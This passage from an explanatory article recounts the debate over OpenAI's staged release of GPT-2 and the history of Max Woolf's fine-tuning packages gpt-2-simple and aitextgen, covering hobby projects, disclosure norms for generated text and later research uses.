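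OpenAI also reported that the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda in line with several extremist ideologies.

Solaiman and colleagues thought generating convincing messages in bulk was still difficult without a lot of human supervision, which fits Weiss rejecting half of what he read. But they expected tools to improve, and warned that easy interfaces could "enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors". Woolf's notebook was already an easy interface, with no means of distinguishing hobbyists from people with worse intentions.

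### The argument over staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it could still hold back the larger models if a smaller one was seriously misused. The delay also gave OpenAI time for the credibility surveys and the detector, and gave the public time to get used to the possibility that a machine had written what they were reading.

Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, followed OpenAI's example and held back some of its own, as did the developers of Grover, a model for generating news articles. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

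While OpenAI held back, two researchers associated with Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of GPT-2 in August 2019, partly to prove that it could be done. Salesforce released CTRL the following month. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and published the smaller versions. They also attributed the early talk of misuse to the media attention that followed the February announcement, which, if right, means OpenAI's warning gave some people the idea of misusing the model.

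Another objection was that defenders needed the large models too. Grover's developers argued for releasing such models because, in their tests, a text generator was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI's most accurate detector, however, was based on RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to generate text. It still needed training samples from the large GPT-2, because detectors trained only on a small model's output did worse on text from a larger one. OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May, so people could train a detector without having the 1.5B model, but they could not test the detector on text from a fine-tuned version of that model.

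The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether staged release worked, because we would expect the same result if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. The final stage is the hardest to defend, because the 774M model had been public since August and readers found its stories almost as credible as those from the 1.5B model. Staging by size also assumes that the number of parameters is a good measure of risk, which was partly true for news stories. But for the Idaho comments, a carefully prepared training file and perhaps a day's reading were enough to make the smallest model convincing, and OpenAI had released that model in February.

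*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats the dispute as one about power as well as safety. A company that keeps a model closed may prevent some harm, but it also decides who can study the model. OpenAI gave four research organizations access to its larger models after long negotiations over the terms, and everyone else had to wait. Solaiman found that developers of language models restricted access more often in the years after GPT-2, especially for powerful models at large companies. Staged release also works only as long as the unreleased part stays secret. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, and someone leaked the model's parameters 12 days later.

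## Hobby projects, labeling and aitextgen, from late 2019

Woolf said he had built gpt-2-simple for comedy, and many of its users wanted jokes, stories or strange names. Their projects differed mostly in how much training text they had and how much of the output they threw away.

### Ship names, reviews, a novel and tweets

Janelle Shane, who blogs about the odd things neural networks produce, used Woolf's notebook for lists of names. On her blog, AI Weirdness (2019), she describes fine-tuning GPT-2 on cat names and the names of effects pedals. Results like "Dangerous But Not Unbearably So" reminded her of the self-aware spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which choose their own names. A reader sent her 236 of Banks's ship names, and she trained the 355M model on them. She had to stop after six steps, a few seconds of training, because the model was already memorizing the list.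 The list comes to perhaps 1,500 tokens, so each step would have covered most of it. Shane picked out the best results, including "Just As Bad As Your Florist" and "Mini Cactus Cake Fight".

Jules Becker had far more text, about 100 MB of album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. With the 355M model, 1,000 steps took about 25 minutes on a free GPU from Paperspace. At roughly four characters per token, the file holds about 25 million tokens, and 1,000 steps cover about 1 million of them. This helps explain why the generated reviews became convincing after a couple of thousand steps but kept improving over tens of thousands.

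Becker put each album's score and genre on separate lines above the review, so a user could prompt the fine-tuned model with "4.5" and "Rock" to get a review of a mediocre rock album. Becker's script generates 50 reviews for each of 168 combinations of score and genre, discards any without a complete sentence, and trims the rest to end at their last period, with no selection by hand. It stores the reviews in a database because generating one on demand would occupy a whole GPU for 5 to 10 seconds. Becker didn't measure whether the reviews suit their scores.

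Generating a novel took much more human work. *How To Fine-Tune GPT-2 So You Can Generate Long-Form Creative Writing* is a journalist's account of using Woolf's notebook to complete NaNoGenMo, an annual challenge to generate a 50,000-word manuscript by computer. The journalist fine-tuned two 355M models, one to invent story ideas and one to write the stories. The first trained on 1.1 million tokens of writing prompts from Reddit, and the second on 1.9 million tokens of prompts and responses, with a label before each part. Both models trained for 42,000 steps, in several sessions because Google's free machines could not run more than 12,000 steps at a time.

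Each morning the journalist generated 10 to 20 pages of prompts, chose the best, and used them to generate 100 to 125 pages of stories. About 350 words in every 10,000 were worth keeping. The finished manuscript has 51,422 words, so at that rate the journalist would have read nearly 1.5 million words in 18 days, or about 80,000 a day. The ratio is presumably a rough estimate.

The two models also had plenty of opportunity to memorize their training files. At one full window per step, 42,000 steps are about 40 passes through the smaller file and 22 through the larger. The small model trained on the Dutch diary had memorized most of its file after about eight passes. The journalist ran the whole manuscript through Quetext, an online plagiarism checker, but comparing it with the two training files would have been a more direct test.

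In January 2020 Woolf published a guide to making parody bots for Twitter. His example was @dril_gpt2, whose owner had used Woolf's notebook to imitate the humorist @dril. The guide includes a script that downloads all of a person's tweets, because Twitter's interface provided only the latest 3,200. Woolf recommended at least 1 MB of text, or tens of thousands of tweets, and no model larger than 355M, because larger models fine-tuned poorly on small files. If the output repeated real tweets, he suggested training for only 200 to 500 steps. One reader followed the guide within two weeks, and familiarcycle's *Adventures in GPT-2 fine-tuning* (2020) calls it "a smooth process".

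Woolf estimated that less than 5% of the generated tweets were good or funny. @dril_gpt2 had posted about 1,500 tweets by then, so its owner may have sorted through 30,000 or more. Weiss had kept 48% of the Idaho comments he read, but they only had to be coherent and relevant.

### Magic cards in any order

Woolf also returned to generating Magic: The Gathering cards. His 2017 network lost the context of a card before finishing it, a problem that GPT-2's longer window solved. The new difficulty was giving users control over the card. If every card in the training data begins with its name, users can supply a name and generate the rest, but they can't supply the rules text and generate a name to fit it.

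In *ai-generated-magic-cards*, Woolf, writing under his user name, minimaxir, describes a way around this. He divides each card into seven labeled fields, such as name, cost, type and rules text. He includes every card ten times, with the fields in a different random order each time, and shuffles the whole file. The model therefore learns to continue from any field. Each label is a single new token in the vocabulary, so the program can easily find the fields in the output.

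Many cards mention their own name in the rules text. Woolf replaces it with "~" because otherwise the model could copy the name from the rules when the name field comes later. The ten versions of each card probably make memorization easier, since most of the wording stays the same.

### Labeling

The public usually sees only the final selection from such a project and often learns little about how it was made. In his September 2019 tutorial, Woolf complained about the growing number of "I trained an AI to generate text" articles, Reddit posts and videos. Their makers mentioned GPT-2 but didn't explain how they had trained it, which he found suspicious because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning. He also cited Keaton Patti's "I forced a bot" movie scripts, which often went viral although no bot had written them.

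Leaving out the method makes an hour with a free notebook look like expert work, and presenting a human-written script as AI output makes the technology look better at comedy than it is. Woolf asked anyone who shared text from gpt-2-simple to link to the package or the notebook, partly so that more people would learn how accessible text generation had become. He acknowledged that this wasn't a legal requirement.

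In his guide to Twitter bots, Woolf wrote that the account's profile should state that GPT-2 generates the tweets, whether a person selects them, who runs the account and whom it imitates. The name and picture should be visibly different from the real person's. He also advised against imitating politicians, "especially Donald Trump".

He later extended these requests to any text from his third package. The README, *aitextgen*, asks people to:

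- state that aitextgen or a GPT-2 model generated the text
- mark parody as parody, and name its target
- say whether a person selected the output
- say who maintains or selects it
- make a good-faith effort to remove text copied verbatim from the training file.

The rule about selection doesn't require people to say how strict the selection was. "Human-curated" could describe both Weiss's comments and the novel, for which the journalist kept about one word in 29. The rule about copying doesn't cover near-copies, such as those Woolf had found among his AskReddit titles. *Genni*, a desktop app that runs on a modified aitextgen, does let users compare generated texts with the original dataset.

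The only penalty in the README is that Woolf may disavow projects that are "deliberately deceptive". The package's MIT license lets people use the software for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice with it, and sets no conditions for the text they generate. Woolf would also have to find out about a project to disavow it, and people who want to deceive have little reason to name their tools. The advice on bots was somewhat more enforceable, because Twitter had its own rules for parody accounts and could remove offenders. The rules are more useful to honest people who aren't sure what to disclose.

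### What aitextgen changed

gpt-2-simple runs on OpenAI's original TensorFlow code. For aitextgen, Woolf switched to PyTorch, a rival library for neural networks, and to Hugging Face's Transformers, which provides many language models through a common interface. Users can therefore download GPT-2 models that other people have fine-tuned, and upload their own. A third library, pytorch-lightning, runs the training and can divide it among several GPUs. Woolf had listed that feature as a future plan for *gpt-2-simple*.

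He also turned the training text into a reusable dataset. The program converts the text into tokens once, on the user's computer, and saves the compressed result. The user can then send it to a remote machine, merge it with other datasets, or train a model on several in turn to blend their styles.

By April 2021, according to its documentation, aitextgen supported GPT-2 up to the 774M size, which gpt-2-simple could not fine-tune on the free machines. It also supported two small versions of GPT Neo, a model from the research group EleutherAI that follows the design of OpenAI's GPT-3. Becker had earlier stayed with gpt-2-simple because aitextgen could then fine-tune only the 124M model.

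aitextgen also added the ability to train a small GPT-2 from scratch without a GPU. In the README's example, the program runs byte pair encoding on a file of Shakespeare's plays to build a vocabulary of fragments common in Shakespeare. It then creates a miniature network with a window of 64 tokens instead of 1,024, which shrinks each attention table from about a million entries to 4,096. Training runs for 50,000 steps with eight windows per step, and prints a sample every 5,000 steps. Woolf's run took about 25 minutes on a 2020 iMac. The finished model can continue a prompt such as "ROMEO:".

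The run processes 25.6 million tokens. If the file is 1.1 MB, like the one in the 2018 tutorial, and a token averages three characters, that is about 70 passes through the file. textgenrnn needed 84 minutes on a CPU for one pass. The computers and networks were different, but the transformer also trains more efficiently because it predicts the next token at all 64 positions in a single calculation, while textgenrnn makes one prediction for each 40-character window.

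However, like a char-RNN, such a model learns all its English from the file, and 64 tokens are only a few lines of dialogue.

| | textgenrnn | gpt-2-simple | aitextgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small recurrent network | GPT-2 | GPT-2 or GPT Neo |
| Main library | Keras | TensorFlow | PyTorch with Transformers |
| Usual token | Character | Word fragment | Word fragment |
| Default context | 40 characters | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens with GPT-2 |
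| Sizes for fine-tuning | About 430,000 parameters | 124M and 355M | GPT-2: 124M, 355M, 774M; GPT Neo: 125M, 350M |
| Training from scratch | Yes | No | Yes |

### Broken dependencies and cheaper alternatives

The packages rely on other people's software, which kept changing. When Google updated the default version of TensorFlow in its notebooks, gpt-2-simple users had to add a line of code to switch back to the old one. Woolf's notebook for that package lists its last update as October 2021.

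aitextgen had similar trouble. The newest release on the Python package index is 0.6.0, which Woolf uploaded with a version of Python from March 2022, so it can't be older than that. A user on the forum of the course provider fast.ai, in *Tips on using aitextgen*, reports that the fine-tuning notebook fails unless people install an old version of pytorch-lightning. The same user missed textgenrnn's dropout setting, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. Changing it in aitextgen was too difficult for this user, who lowered the learning rate in stages instead.

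Some of Woolf's plans remained unfinished. He had hoped to use TPUs, Google's AI chips, with both GPT-2 packages. In aitextgen, the training loss goes down on a TPU, but other problems make the feature unusable. The README for version 0.6.0 describes a future online service for building Twitter, Slack and Discord bots "with just a few clicks". Computing cost was the main obstacle, and Woolf invited venture capitalists to get in touch. The README still lists generation by labeled fields as a future feature, although the Magic card tools already use it.

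By then, fine-tuning a small model had also become less attractive. In July 2020 Woolf tested GPT-3 by having it write tweets and found 30–40% of them funny enough to use, compared with 5–10% for GPT-2. On March 1, 2023 OpenAI let programmers use the model behind ChatGPT for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of GPT-3. That was slightly less than it charged for a fine-tuned version of one of its small GPT-3 models, and less than the third of a cent it had cost to generate a full-length text with the smallest GPT-2 on Cloud Run after the free allowance ran out.

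Woolf wrote that month that the new service made most other text-generating AI obsolete. He had just spent a month and a lot of money on a new model for Magic cards. With ChatGPT, he needed about an hour to write instructions that included one example card, and the model could then produce cards based on Darth Vader or SpongeBob SquarePants. He gave no measurements comparing the two. He found it hard to stay motivated to maintain aitextgen unless he could find another niche for it. He still saw reasons for companies to train their own models, such as outages, future price increases and strict content filters.

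In May 2025 Woolf looked back on about a decade of work on text generation, from char-RNNs to ChatGPT. By then he was using Anthropic's Claude at BuzzFeed to sort thousands of articles into new categories. He had no labeled examples to train a conventional classifier on, so he listed the categories in the instructions and set the temperature to 0. He didn't use language models to write his blog, partly because he thought that would misrepresent who the author was.

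Woolf's recent software has a similar purpose to gpt-2-simple, but for models that run on other companies' servers. The *Open Source* section of his blog describes gemimg, a package he made in 2025 because Google's interface for generating images was difficult to use. In May 2026 he was comparing text models that had list prices of $0.10 or less per million input tokens, at most a twentieth of what ChatGPT had cost programmers in 2023.

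gpt-2-simple has nevertheless turned up in new research. Sanya (2026), in *Using machine learning to build public policy agenda from social media conversations*, used it to look for issues that mattered to people during Uganda's 2020/2021 general elections. Sanya, a researcher at Makerere University in Kampala, collected 56,737 tweets over ten weeks, of which 12,272 remained after removing retweets. Software grouped the tweets into topics, from which Sanya chose 75 keywords, such as "hospital", "land" and "police", and retrieved 100 tweets for each. The resulting 7,500 tweets, after cleaning, were the training text for the 124M model, which ran for 1,000 steps on a Colaboratory notebook.

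Sanya chose GPT-2 because its smaller versions were public and Python packages existed for fine-tuning them. The newest alternative in the paper is GPT-3, so the experiments may predate publication by several years.

English majors rated the generated texts, which were up to 50 tokens long. Sanya reports "very good" agreement among the raters on readability and "good" agreement on coherence, but this measures how similar the ratings were, not how high they were. Other respondents judged whether the statements raised important policy issues, after Sanya had corrected the wording or context of a few.

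It is also unclear what the generated statements add to the tweets. A fine-tuned GPT-2 can bring in subjects from its original training, as the diary model did with Macaulay Culkin. A generated sentence about hospitals is therefore weaker evidence of public concern than the 100 tweets Sanya had already retrieved for that keyword.
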